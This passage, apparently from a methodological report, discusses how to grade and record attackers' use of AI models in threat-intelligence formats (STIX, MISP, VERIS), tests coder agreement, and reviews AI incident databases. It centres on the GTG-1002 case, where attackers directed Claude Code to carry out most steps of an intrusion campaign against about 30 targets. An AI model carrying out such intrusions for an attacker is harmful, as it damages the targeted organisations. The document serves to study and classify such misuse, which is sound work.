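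A provider can know from its logs what its model did without knowing much about the attackers' other equipment, so the lack of indicators doesn't by itself make the operation doubtful. The critics' point is about who can check Anthropic's claims, some of which need checking more than others.

The weakest claim is that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic bases it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Requests arrived at several per second, too fast for anyone to have read each reply before the next request went out. (Anthropic first said thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) But the attackers' own software also tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next, and tempo can't show how the decisions were divided between Claude and that software.

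Two examples in the report show that the percentage of work attributed to people depends on how work is measured. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while a person spends two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours in a database, while a person spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 1% to 14% of the work in these examples, while Anthropic estimates that they contributed 10–20% of the total effort across the whole operation.

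MITRE's page for the campaign doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, because every row cites Anthropic, and the many news articles don't confirm it either. One of the roughly 30 targets could confirm the intrusion by publishing traffic from the same hours as the requests in Anthropic's logs, but that wouldn't show what Claude did. To confirm Claude's part, an outside investigator would have to read the logs under a confidentiality agreement, or someone would have to find the attackers' server with Claude's commands still on it. The investigator could also recalculate the 80–90% figure using a stated unit, such as the share of commands that no person had approved.

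### A rule for grading

Intelligence analysts have long graded the source and the information separately. The Admiralty code, which NATO members use, gives the source a letter for reliability and the information a number for credibility. The letter depends heavily on the source's track record, and few companies have much of one on attackers' use of AI. A workable version for this purpose would base it on what the source had and whether others can check it:

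- **A:** records of the model's requests or output, with enough published for others to check.
- **B:** the same kind of records, unpublished.
- **C:** only files or traces that the attack left behind.
- **D:** somebody else's account.

The number applies to one field at a time. The first three correspond to high, moderate and low confidence in the table for the water utility:

- **1:** observers with separate data agree on the value.
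- **2:** one observer has a specific output or action of the model that shows it.
- **3:** the signs are indirect, such as style, speed or an installed chat program.
- **4:** the source only asserts it, or the evidence conflicts.

A coder enters the value if the number is 1 or 2. Otherwise, the coder enters "unknown" and keeps the grade. The number never improves just because more outlets repeat a claim. This matters because Unit 42 has found that AI-enabled campaigns are more visible in the media than in actual attacks.

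| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The attacker in the Mexican breach used Claude | A1 |
| That attacker's agent waited for approval while searching the water utility | A3 |
| The GTG-1002 attackers used Claude | B2 |
| Claude did 80–90% of the work in GTG-1002 | B3 |
| FunkSec's developer used a model | C3 |
| The makers of the fake recipe app used a model | C4 |

A single score would hide the difference between A3 and B2. Outsiders can check the source in the Mexican case, but its evidence isn't enough to settle that field. The evidence in GTG-1002 is direct, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine it. More analysis of the Mexican conversations might turn the 3 into a 2. More analysis of Anthropic's report won't turn the B into an A, because Anthropic would have to publish some of its records first. The number would stay at 2 until somebody with separate data also found that Claude was used.

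## Storing AI involvement in STIX, MISP and VERIS records

A value such as "chosen steps" is useful for counting only if programs in different organisations can find and read it the same way. An analyst can already add such a value to a STIX record. MISP would need a new set of tags, and VERIS would need a change to its schema, the file that defines which fields a record may contain.

### A property on the "uses" relationship in STIX

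A STIX file is a collection of objects written in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Recording one step of an attack takes three objects: a campaign, an attack pattern (STIX's name for a technique) and a "uses" relationship that links them. MITRE's *Relationship Types* explains that ATT&CK has no separate object for a procedure. The "uses" relationship represents the procedure, and its free-text description contains the details.

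In STIX, the relationship linking a group or campaign to an attack pattern is the natural place to record that a model carried out a step, because a value on the attack pattern itself, such as Automated Collection, would apply to every group and campaign that used the technique.

STIX 2.1 lets anyone add fields through an extension definition, an object that gives the new fields a permanent identifier, a version number and a schema. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), a list of corrections to the standard, refers to a worked example of adding properties to a relationship, so an AI extension wouldn't require changing STIX. The record below covers data collection in GTG-1002. Its identifiers are invented, and for brevity it omits the model's role, the attack stage, the timing and the model access.

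```json
{
  "type": "relationship",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "relationship--0a1b2c3d-1111-4111-8111-000000000001",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--0a1b2c3d-5555-4555-8555-000000000005",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "relationship_type": "uses",
  "source_ref": "campaign--0a1b2c3d-2222-4222-8222-000000000002",
  "target_ref": "attack-pattern--0a1b2c3d-3333-4333-8333-000000000003",
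  "description": "Claude Code collected and processed data.",
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--0a1b2c3d-4444-4444-8444-000000000004": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "ai_involvement": "found",
      "involvement_level": "chosen-steps",
      "human_decisions": "launch-only",
      "observer": "ai-provider",
      "evidence_basis": "provider-logs",
      "evidence_grades": {
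        "ai_involvement": "B2",
        "involvement_level": "B2"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A program can now search for one value to find every step in which a model chose its own actions, whichever company made the model. The record also lists its creator (`created_by_ref`), which might be MITRE, separately from the observer, here Anthropic. If ten databases copy the record, a researcher can see that they all depend on the same observer.

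If a source reports that attackers used AI for discovery but doesn't name a technique, there is no relationship to extend. The analyst could instead put the same extension on the campaign object and record the attack stage there. In the Mexican breach, the attacker hacked several victims by hand and others with AI, so one technique may need two relationships, one for each method. Anyone counting techniques would have to count those two relationships as one technique.

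MITRE treats a campaign as an indirect user of every technique that its software uses. This works for LameHug, whose two requests to a model are fixed. But if MITRE listed Claude Code as software and linked it to every technique it can perform, a campaign that used it only to write a script would appear to have used them all.

If MITRE added these fields to ATT&CK today, it would probably give them names that begin with `x_mitre_`. MITRE's *Extending STIX* says that ATT&CK still adds fields this way, although the method is older and deprecated, and that MITRE hopes to create extension definitions one day. A field called `x_mitre_ai_involvement` could hold the same value, but programs would have to look for it in a different place.

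### Machine tags in MISP

MISP users label their data with machine tags. *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) traces these tags to a 2007 scheme for adding locations to photographs. A tag has a namespace, a predicate and usually a value. In `admiralty-scale:information-credibility="1"`, the namespace is the Admiralty scale, the predicate is the credibility of the information, and the value "1" means other sources have confirmed it. A taxonomy is a published list of the tags in one namespace.

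MISP's public directory has more than 150 taxonomies. Judging by the descriptions in IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2026), none of those listed in January is for attackers' use of AI. The AI-related ones cover types of bias, a safety benchmark, failures of machine-learning systems and the origin of information. In March, MISP announced a taxonomy for the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't cover attackers' use of AI either. MISP users can also apply labels from ATLAS, but those are mainly for attacks on AI.

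The closest match is `information-origin`, which distinguishes human-generated from AI-generated information. An analyst could put its AI-generated tag on a phishing email. But if the tag is applied to the whole event (MISP's container for a report and its data), a reader could reasonably conclude that AI wrote the report.

A new namespace would avoid this confusion, with tags such as `attacker-ai:involvement="found"` and `attacker-ai:level="chosen-steps"`. Its designers would have to decide where the tags go, because a taxonomy applies only to whole events by default. If Halden's attacker has a chatbot draft the email and an agent search the network, the event gets two role tags, "content" and "commands", and two level tags, "artefact" and "chosen steps". Nothing connects each role to its level, so a reader can't tell whether the agent ran the commands or the attacker copied them from a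 chatbot.

Tagging individual attributes, such as the email or a recovered script, solves this when there is one to tag, but a provider's account of what its model did may not include any. It therefore makes sense to give the event only the involvement tag and the highest level reached, and to record the rest on attributes or in a linked STIX record. A recovered prompt can go in its own object. Dulaunoy's note on a documentation change, *chg* (2023), lists one called `ai-chat-prompt`.

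MISP taxonomies can also give each value a number from 0 to 100 for filtering and scoring. The Admiralty taxonomy gives 50 to both "possibly true" and "truth cannot be judged". An AI taxonomy should give no number to "unknown" and "not examined", because if they had a value of 50, a program that averaged the numbers would treat a lack of evidence as moderate evidence.

Existing tags can use the same words or letters as the codebook but mean something different. For example, the codebook's grades shouldn't go in MISP's Admiralty tags, because a C in the codebook means the source had only files or traces, while a C in MISP means "fairly reliable".

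### Where AI would fit in VERIS

VERIS has four axes: actor, action, asset and attribute (the kind of damage). The action axis has seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes a separate axis, the value chain, for what attackers build or acquire beforehand.

None of these axes or action categories is specific to AI. VERIS keeps its individual values in a separate file that may change more often than the schema, so a coder should check that file for the version in use. The major new feature under consideration for version 2.0 would record the order of events, which would help coders record the attack stage but not AI involvement. Verizon's annual breach report uses VERIS but relied on another source for AI in its 2026 edition. TechTarget reports that Verizon's researchers worked with Anthropic and classified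 attackers' AI use by ATT&CK technique.

The best place to record AI involvement in VERIS would be inside each action category. For Halden, the social action would have the level "artefact" for the email, and the hacking action would have the level "chosen steps" for the agent. This is less precise than a STIX relationship, because one hacking entry can cover both a stolen password and an exploited flaw. AI use before the attack, such as The Gentlemen's tool-building, would go under development in the value chain.

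The asset axis should cover only the victim's own AI, such as Halden's chat assistant. Attacks on AI and attacks using AI would then fall on separate axes, and an incident that was both would have an entry on each. The actor axis is a poor fit for the attacker's model because a person or group still chose to attack.

Version 1.3.6 of the VERIS Community Database schema forbids unlisted top-level fields, so a record with an added field for AI involvement would fail validation. Analysts can instead use the "plus" section, which VERIS provides for an organisation's own additions. This is enough for a trial, but other organisations may not read that section.

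A standard field would also have to default to "not examined", which would be an exception to the way VERIS handles gaps. One of the VERIS scripts makes incomplete records valid by filling in "unknown", but in the codebook "unknown" means that somebody looked for AI and couldn't tell. If the script filled in thousands of old records this way, investigators would appear to have examined them all for AI.

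### A working precedent from vulnerability records

GCVE, a decentralised system for identifying and publishing software vulnerabilities, already has a similar extension for a different purpose. The extension, BCP-05-X-01, records whether AI or other automated processing helped to create or analyse a vulnerability record. GCVE (2026) published version 1.2 in June. Dulaunoy (2026) presents the system in *GCVE* on behalf of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

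The extension has four levels. "None" means no AI or automation, "assisted" means a human remained the main author or decision-maker, "augmented" means AI materially changed or enriched the information, and "generated" means AI produced the content with little or no human input. An annotation can apply to the whole record or to one field. It can include the model's name, version and provider, the extent of human review of the output, and the organisation that is the source of the claim.

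GCVE already uses the extension in published data. GCVE (2026) describes a program that reads vulnerability descriptions and predicts their severity with a small language model. The program adds each prediction to the record with an annotation marking it as model-generated. Users who distrust machine-made ratings can filter them out and keep the original data.

Much of this design would also work for attackers, with some changes:

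| GCVE field | Closest field for an attack | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (record or field) | Campaign or single "uses" relationship | Very little |
| AI level | Level of involvement | Measure what the model did, not how much it wrote |
| Human review | Human decisions retained | Record approval before an action, not checking afterwards |
| Models | Model access | Expect to know the provider at most |
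| Source of the claim | Observer | Name both the observer and the publisher |
| No equivalent | Evidence basis and grade | Add both |

GCVE's treatment of the source is especially useful because its format records the publisher of an annotation separately from the organisation responsible for the model's contribution. A database could similarly name itself as publisher and Anthropic as observer.

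GCVE's levels don't transfer well to attacks. A phishing email that a model wrote and the commands that LameHug received from a model would both be "generated", although a person sent the email and LameHug ran the commands by itself. "None" excludes all automated processing, so an attack that used an ordinary script wouldn't qualify. "Generated" is also GCVE's highest level, whereas Sophos uses "AI-generated" for the lightest use of AI, so a program that matched the labels by name would equate opposite ends of the two scales.

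The biggest difference is that a GCVE producer knows whether it used AI to write a record, while an incident responder has to infer what the attacker did. A producer that enters "none" is describing its own work. A responder can usually say only that there was no sign of a model, so a record of an attack needs "unknown", "not examined" and an evidence grade, which GCVE can leave out.

The two kinds of annotation also need clearly different names, because they can appear in the same record. Suppose an attacker writes an exploit by hand and an analyst uses a chatbot to summarise the attack. A search for "AI-generated" would find the analyst's summary, and the attack could be miscounted as AI-assisted.

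### How values get lost

GCVE producers can explicitly set the level to "none", which distinguishes a record made without AI from one whose producer never added the extension. A carelessly written program can easily lose this distinction, because many programming languages return an empty value for a missing field, and the program then treats that value as "no".

If a database merges 500 records that use an AI extension with 1,500 that don't, a program that treats a missing AI field as a "no" will count all 1,500 as attacks without AI. When the producer of the 1,500 later adopts the extension, AI involvement will appear to rise, just as it can when a form has no "not examined" option. The program should leave out records without the field and report how many it left out.

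Conversion between formats can remove the field. GCVE tells users that software without support for its extension can safely discard it. Discarding it is safe for someone patching a vulnerability, but it makes counts unreliable because a value of "found" becomes a missing value. Converting from ATT&CK to VERIS is harder because one technique can correspond to several VERIS values and one value to several techniques. If a model carried out only one of three techniques that correspond to the same hacking value, the VERIS record can't show which one.

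As a simple safeguard, a producer can repeat the main values in a fixed sentence in the description, such as "AI involvement: found; level: chosen steps; observer: AI provider." Free text is harder to count than a custom field, but it is more likely to be kept when a record is converted. Before sharing data, the producer should also convert a few records to the other format and back, then compare them with the originals.

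Private extensions stay in a record when it is shared, but they may be useless to the recipient. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) permits them for experiments and sharing within trusted groups, but OASIS doesn't list them in its public repository. Recipients are free to ignore any extension. If they don't have its schema, a STIX validator should accept whatever it contains, so a record with the misspelled level "chosen-stpes" would pass validation but not appear in searches for "chosen-steps".

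Publishing the extension helps only if others adopt it. The security vendor dogesec has published a proof of concept for storing prompts in a custom STIX object. If another vendor designed its own object for prompts, both could be valid STIX, but a search for one would miss the other. OASIS's repository makes a shared design easier to find, and it can link to extensions stored elsewhere. But contributors who keep developing their own copy outside the repository must give it a different name, so a shared extension can still split into two versions. Producers would benefit from agreeing on one maintained version before they code many cases, because merging two sets of fields later would mean checking every definition again.

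## Testing whether coders agree

Two databases can adopt the same AI fields and still publish different figures, because their coders may read the definitions differently. One coder might record LameHug as "set steps" and another as "chosen steps", and neither would notice unless somebody compared their records. Inter-coder agreement is how often independent coders give the same case the same value, corrected for chance. To test it, two or more people code the same cases from the same sources without seeing each other's answers.

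### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and mark each one "AI" or "no AI".

| | Second coder: AI | Second coder: no AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First coder: no AI | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But two people who rarely answer "AI" would agree on most incidents even without reading the reports. The first coder answered "AI" 14% of the time and the second 12%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would be expected to say "AI" for 1.7% of incidents (0.14 × 0.12) and "no AI" for 75.7% (0.86 × 0.88). Chance agreement is therefore about 0.774.

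Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Many researchers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which 0.56 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

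Kappa is a better guide than raw agreement here. At least one coder answered "AI" for 18 incidents, but both did for only 8. The coders' totals are similar mainly because their disagreements cancel out. Anyone who used the records to study individual AI-assisted attacks would get quite a different set from each coder.

Kappa tends to be low for rare categories. Suppose the coders had the same ten disagreements, but both said "AI" for 45 incidents and "no AI" for 45. Kappa would be 0.80. If they both said "AI" for only one incident and "no AI" for 89, it would be about 0.12. When nearly every answer is "no AI", chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements can bring actual agreement down almost to the level expected by chance. Kappa could therefore rise as attackers' use of AI becomes more common, even if the coders get no better, and fall again once nearly every attack involves AI.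 Publishing the four counts in the table along with kappa lets readers see when the rarity of a category has lowered it.

Small samples also make kappa imprecise. By a common approximation, the 95% interval for the 100 incidents runs from 0.30 to 0.82. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures at AI services, reports an excellent kappa of 0.89 for root causes. But that figure comes from 31 double-coded cases, and its interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

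### When to use Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also about 0.56 for the 100 incidents, so it adds nothing when two coders fill in a yes-or-no field. It is better when there are more than two coders, some coders skipped some cases, or the values have an order.

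The levels of involvement are ordered from "advice" through "artefact" and "set steps" to "chosen steps". Suppose two coders assign levels to 40 attacks, with each level equally common, and disagree on 10. If alpha is calculated without regard to the order, it is about 0.67 whichever levels the coders disagree on. If the order is included, alpha is about 0.90 when every disagreement is between neighbouring levels, and about 0.11 when every one is between "advice" and "chosen steps".

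"Unknown" cannot be ranked in that order. An analyst can treat it as a missing value, but should then measure separately whether the coders agree on when to enter it. Otherwise, a coder who enters "unknown" for every hard case will appear very reliable.

Another difficulty is that coders record a level only after finding AI involvement. In the 100 incidents above, only 8 would have a level from both coders. At that rate, coders would have to double-code about 625 random incidents to get 50 such cases. Double-coding an extra batch of likely AI cases would take much less work, but the database would need to report their results separately from those of the random sample.

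### How well people agree in practice

The closest task that researchers have studied in detail is mapping written reports to ATT&CK techniques. Coders assigned techniques to sentences in three studies: *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026). For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers had the easier job of judging how well a report supported labels it already had.

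| Study | Material that two people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 150 reports | Kappa 0.76, before anyone settled disputes |
| Della Penna and colleagues | Reports on the hacking group APT29 | Alpha 0.70 |
| Ryan and colleagues | Samples of 195 and 98 sentences, from 83 reports | Mean kappa 0.68 across 114 techniques, after relabelling |
| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* | 147 existing labels in 25 reports | Weighted kappa 0.67, which counts larger disagreements more heavily |

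All four results are around 0.7, but the averages hide a lot of variation. Even after Ryan and colleagues' coders looked again at 981 sentences with low agreement, agreement on 49 of the 114 techniques still didn't exceed 0.7. The coders found 27 techniques only once each in 2,076 sentences, which is too rarely to measure agreement on them.

Measured agreement also depends on whether annotations made by only one coder are counted. In one report that Della Penna and colleagues used, one coder made 22 annotations and the other made 19. They had 11 in common and agreed on 8 of those, which is 73% of the shared annotations but only 27% of the 30 that at least one of them made. Coders of AI involvement could have the same problem if they divide an attack into steps differently, so they should agree on the list of steps before anyone compares the values they assigned to each step.

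Cheng and colleagues found three common causes of disagreement. Some sentences described two actions, some implied a technique without stating it, and some made the attacker's goal clear but not the method. The second would probably cause the most trouble when coding AI involvement. A report that attackers "automated" their reconnaissance may hint at an AI agent, but that isn't enough to code AI involvement as "found".

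People who classify AI incidents have similar difficulties. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had two people label 300 records of how organisations responded to AI failures, using up to five of 32 categories per record. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one chose. The index was 0.66 overall, and the coders chose identical sets for only 27% of the records. Pooled kappa was 0.76, but only 0.17 for the category on protections against conflicts of interest. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders who tagged AI security incidents had a mean Jaccard index of 0.71, though they tested their agreement on only five incidents.

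None of these studies asked coders whether an attacker had used AI. But even with training and careful definitions, coders in the ATT&CK studies reached agreement scores of only about 0.7, so coders filling in a new AI field are unlikely to do much better at first.

### Two mappings of GTG-1002

Anthropic and MITRE have each mapped GTG-1002 to ATT&CK, so comparing their mappings gives a rough test of whether coders agree. Guru and colleagues, who did Anthropic's mapping, count 30 techniques in 13 tactics, while MITRE lists 26 entries. The totals are close, but none of the three techniques that Guru and colleagues name as examples is on MITRE's page.

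| Technique that Anthropic names | Related entry on MITRE's page |
|---|---|
| Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) | Valid Accounts (T1078), for signing in to internal systems with stolen credentials |
| Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), for breaking in through a flaw in a server |
| Archive Collected Data (T1560) | Local Data Staging (T1074.001), for storing data in files before taking it out |

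MITRE also lists Generate Content (T1683), which Anthropic couldn't have used because it mapped the operation to version 18, before that technique existed. If both counts treat sub-techniques as separate entries, the two lists share at most 25 of at least 31 distinct entries, so their Jaccard index is at most 0.81 and could be much lower.

The difference in versions explains Generate Content but not the other three, which were in ATT&CK long before version 18. Different evidence better explains SSH, a common way to sign in to another computer. Anthropic worked from summaries of the attackers' account activity, which could easily mention SSH, while MITRE relied on public reporting.

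Evidence is probably only part of the explanation, though. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, yet none of its 26 entries belongs to that tactic. If the public report made the goal clear but not the method, MITRE's analysts may have left the technique out, while other coders would have chosen the most likely one. Or MITRE's analysts may have thought that Valid Accounts covered the step. Halden's analyst recorded a sign-in with a stolen password as Remote Services, and either choice is reasonable. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, found the same problem in commercial security products. For 37 threats that at least two products could detect, companies had applied ATT&CK labels in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways".

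The missing tactic, lateral movement, was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker in Anthropic's data. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A researcher who used MITRE's entries to count campaigns in which a model moved through a network would miss GTG-1002.

A proper experiment would change one thing at a time. Two people could map Anthropic's public report to the same version of ATT&CK, so any differences between their mappings would come from judgement. They could then map the account summaries, and any techniques they added would come from the extra evidence.

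### How to double-code

Testing starts with a pilot in which all coders classify the same 10 to 20 incidents, including awkward ones such as LameHug, and then discuss their differences. Cheng and colleagues gave their coders a 20-page guide, a qualification test and five pilot reports, with extra guidance for those whose kappa was below 0.60. Without enough training, low agreement may reflect the coders' inexperience more than problems with the codebook. *AnnoCTR* (2024), which presents a set of labelled threat reports, warns that its agreement figures are probably too low because the second coder had no time for extended training.

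After the pilot, two coders independently code a random sample of the database. They need the same documents and version of the codebook, and they shouldn't see earlier labels. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposes letting coders consult past labels when a report has few technical details. That may make everyday coding more consistent, but in an agreement test two coders could match because they copied the same old label.

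The database's maintainers should calculate agreement before the coders discuss their answers. A third person then settles each dispute by citing the rule that decides it. If no existing rule decides it, the codebook needs a new rule. For example, coders might disagree about whether an AI summary above search results counts as a specific output of a model, and the maintainers could add that case to the rule for "found". The coders should test the revised rule on fresh incidents, because they will agree on the ones they have just discussed.

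Old records also need checking whenever a rule changes. If the new rule affects only the boundary between "set steps" and "chosen steps", coders can recheck only the records with those two values. Each record should include the codebook version, so that users can tell which ones still follow the old rule.

Coders can also come to apply the same rules differently over time. Cheng and colleagues had each coder relabel 5% of their earlier sentences halfway through, and hid 15 sentences with known answers among the rest. Anyone who got less than 85% of the hidden sentences right had their batch reviewed.

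Coders can agree and still be wrong, so it is useful to test them on cases with known answers. For example, two people who coded the Mexican breach from Check Point's article alone would both miss the manual break-ins. A database's maintainers could build a test from cases in which provider logs or recovered chats establish what the model did. They would give coders only the victim's account of each case and measure how often the coders correctly answered "unknown" instead of guessing.

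The database's maintainers should then publish, for each field, the number of double-coded cases, the count of each pair of answers, raw agreement, and kappa or alpha with its interval. A single average for the whole codebook could hide unreliable coding of the level field if coders almost always agree on the observer field.

### Language models as coders

A language model can code far more cases than a person can. In tests for SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, people took an average of 41 minutes to extract technical indicators and their context from a report, while models took about 3.3 minutes. But models' accuracy varies a great deal. Researchers usually measure it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

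Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on assigning ATT&CK techniques to sentences. The best scored 0.22, and one that could look up MITRE's definitions reached 0.32. Cheng and colleagues used whole reports, and GPT-4o scored 0.58 when told in a single prompt to reason step by step. It scored 0.87 when they split the job into listing the attacker's actions, finding the passage that supported each one, proposing five techniques and checking each against MITRE's definition. But the single-prompt method scored 0.13 on a different set of reports, so a published score is a poor guide to how well a model will do on another database.

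Newer models will probably do better, but they can't remove ambiguity from the definitions. In 2025, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues compared existing methods in *SoK* and found a performance limit that none seemed able to pass. They called for more research into ambiguity in the categories.

A model can give the same answer every time without being accurate. Cheng and colleagues ran both of their methods three times on 50 reports. The single prompt was steadier but much less accurate, averaging 0.552 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the longer process averaged 0.819 with a standard deviation of 0.010. In the example with 100 incidents, a model that labeled every incident "no AI" would be perfectly consistent and would match the first coder 86% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

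Neither repeated runs of one model nor a second model can replace a second coder. SentinelOne compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they tended to make the same mistakes on some fields. It also found that models can switch between defensible answers when the evidence is ambiguous, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. This switching can help a person identify cases to check.

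Popchanovska and colleagues got more encouraging results with GPT-5-mini. Its kappa with their two human coders was 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.76 between the humans. But all three were labelling short statements that GPT-5-mini had already extracted from news articles. In a separate check of 375 statements, 13% were unfaithful to the source, mostly because they left out its hedging or attribution. In a database of attacks, such an omission could turn "the attacker probably used a chatbot" into "the attacker used a chatbot". Coders who saw only the extracted statement would all agree on the label "found", even though the source was hedged.

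The model should therefore read the original source and the codebook's definitions, and quote the passage that supports each value. It also needs to be able to answer "unknown". SentinelOne measures two errors, giving no answer when the evidence supports one and giving an answer when it doesn't. For AI involvement, the second error is probably worse, because it records AI use that nobody has established.

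People should then compare the model's answers, field by field, with settled human answers for cases that nobody used to write the prompt, and repeat the test whenever the model or the wording changes. SentinelOne found that just rephrasing the names of fields and values affected accuracy. A new model can also require a different confidence threshold. Cheng and colleagues' process accepted a technique if the model's confidence was at least 0.7, which worked well for GPT-4o but let through too many wrong techniques with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raising the threshold to 0.85 improved Gemini's F1 from 0.62 to 0.71.

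Each record should also list the model and version used to code it, separately from the model the attacker used, so that the database's maintainers can find and recheck the affected cases if they later discover a fault in the coding model.

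## How AI incident databases handle attacks that used AI

AI incident databases collect attacks that used AI alongside robotaxi crashes, invented legal citations and discriminatory hiring tools. The people who run them chose fields that suit all of these, so an attack usually becomes one entry that names the model and the harm, with a sentence or two on how the attacker used the model.

### What gets into the AI Incident Database

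The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether AI is implicated, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

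Before admitting an attack, an AIID editor has to guess Y₀, the outcome without AI, which nobody observed. This is close to asking about uplift. If Halden's attacker had only used a chatbot to fix the grammar of the phishing email, the clerk would probably have clicked anyway, and a strict editor would leave the case out. The AIID's threshold is therefore higher than "any use of a model", so its counts aren't comparable with counts that use that broader definition.

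Anyone can submit a report, meaning a source such as a news article or court filing, to the AIID through a web form. If the AIID already has an incident for the same event, an editor attaches the report to it. Otherwise, the editor creates an incident with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in four fields: who developed the AI system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. An attacker counts as a deployer. A coordinated campaign can be one incident, and editors can add separate incidents for victims whose cases are documented separately.

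The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists the operation as Incident 1263, with 34 reports. It lists Anthropic as the developer and the attackers as deployers under three overlapping tags. The systems listed include Claude Code, the Model Context Protocol and "AI agent systems". Only the description gives the stages of the attack, the roughly 30 targets and the estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

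The incident's recorded date is 13 November 2025, the day Anthropic published its report, although Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. Under the guide, editors should use the date of the event first and a publication date only as a last resort. A quarterly count based on the recorded date would put the incident in the fourth quarter of 2025 instead of the third.

### Searching the AIID for attacks

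No single filter isolates the attacks that used AI. Some filters use the editors' tags, and others use taxonomies that outside groups contribute and are responsible for, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*.

| Filter | Problem |
|---|---|
| Deployer tag "Malicious actors" | It finds a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, but GTG-1002 doesn't have the tag. |
| System tag "AI agent systems" | It finds GTG-1002, but also covers agents that did damage with no attacker involved. |
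| MIT taxonomy, intent "Intentional" | It includes harm that companies and governments caused on purpose. |
| MIT taxonomy, subdomain 4.2 | It combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm. |

The first problem is inconsistent tagging. The AI Incident Database's *Malicious actors* page covers people who deployed AI to do harm. GTG-1002 fits that description, but the editors gave the group more specific tags instead. Atherton and McGregor now recommend pairing each specific tag with a broad, reusable one, which would fix the problem if editors also updated older entries.

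None of the searchable fields records the attack stage or the level of involvement. The taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, lets users search by sector and the basis on which harm was distributed. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers an AI system's goal, technology and technical failure. These categories work well for a system that malfunctions, but Claude Code mostly did what the GTG-1002 attackers wanted.

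The "timing" field in the MIT taxonomy records whether a risk arose before or after the AI system was deployed, not when in an attack the model ran. The "entity" field records the main cause as AI, human or other. A coder could reasonably choose "human" for GTG-1002 because people chose the targets, or "AI" because Claude carried out most of the steps.

The MIT taxonomy separates attacks on AI, which have their own subdomain (2.2), from attacks using AI. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered 988 classified incidents, of which 283 (29%) were under malicious actors. These included 193 for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 for disinformation, surveillance and influence. If each incident has only one subdomain, the other six were for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm combined.

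Six is probably far too low, even by the AIID's own definition. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reported that the AIID had 1,140 incidents in August 2025, so the 988 leave out many entries, possibly including GTG-1002. Some cyberattacks may also have been classified as fraud. A phishing email that leads to a break-in fits both categories, and a coder who focused on the email would choose fraud.

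Deepfake frauds are easier to find because the AIID guide has tags for scammers and deepfake technology, and the MIT taxonomy has a fraud subdomain. In one case in China, fraudsters allegedly used face-swapping to get past facial recognition and steal money. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse list it as an AI security incident in *When it comes to AI incidents*, a 2025 OECD blog post, and link to entries in both the AIID and the OECD's monitor. But facial recognition is also an AI system, so this was both an attack using AI and an attack on AI. If the case is assigned only one subdomain, a search by subdomain can't show both.

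The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies the AIID's reports with a language model and adds ratings such as severity and impact on national security. An earlier version put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, under malicious actors. Of the 426 malicious cases, 329 were fraud, scams or manipulation, and the other 97 were disinformation and cyberattacks combined. The current version carries a warning that reporting is voluntary and that users should treat trends as indicative. Its developers also keep revising the classifier, so a category can grow just because the tool changed.

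### The OECD's monitor and reporting framework

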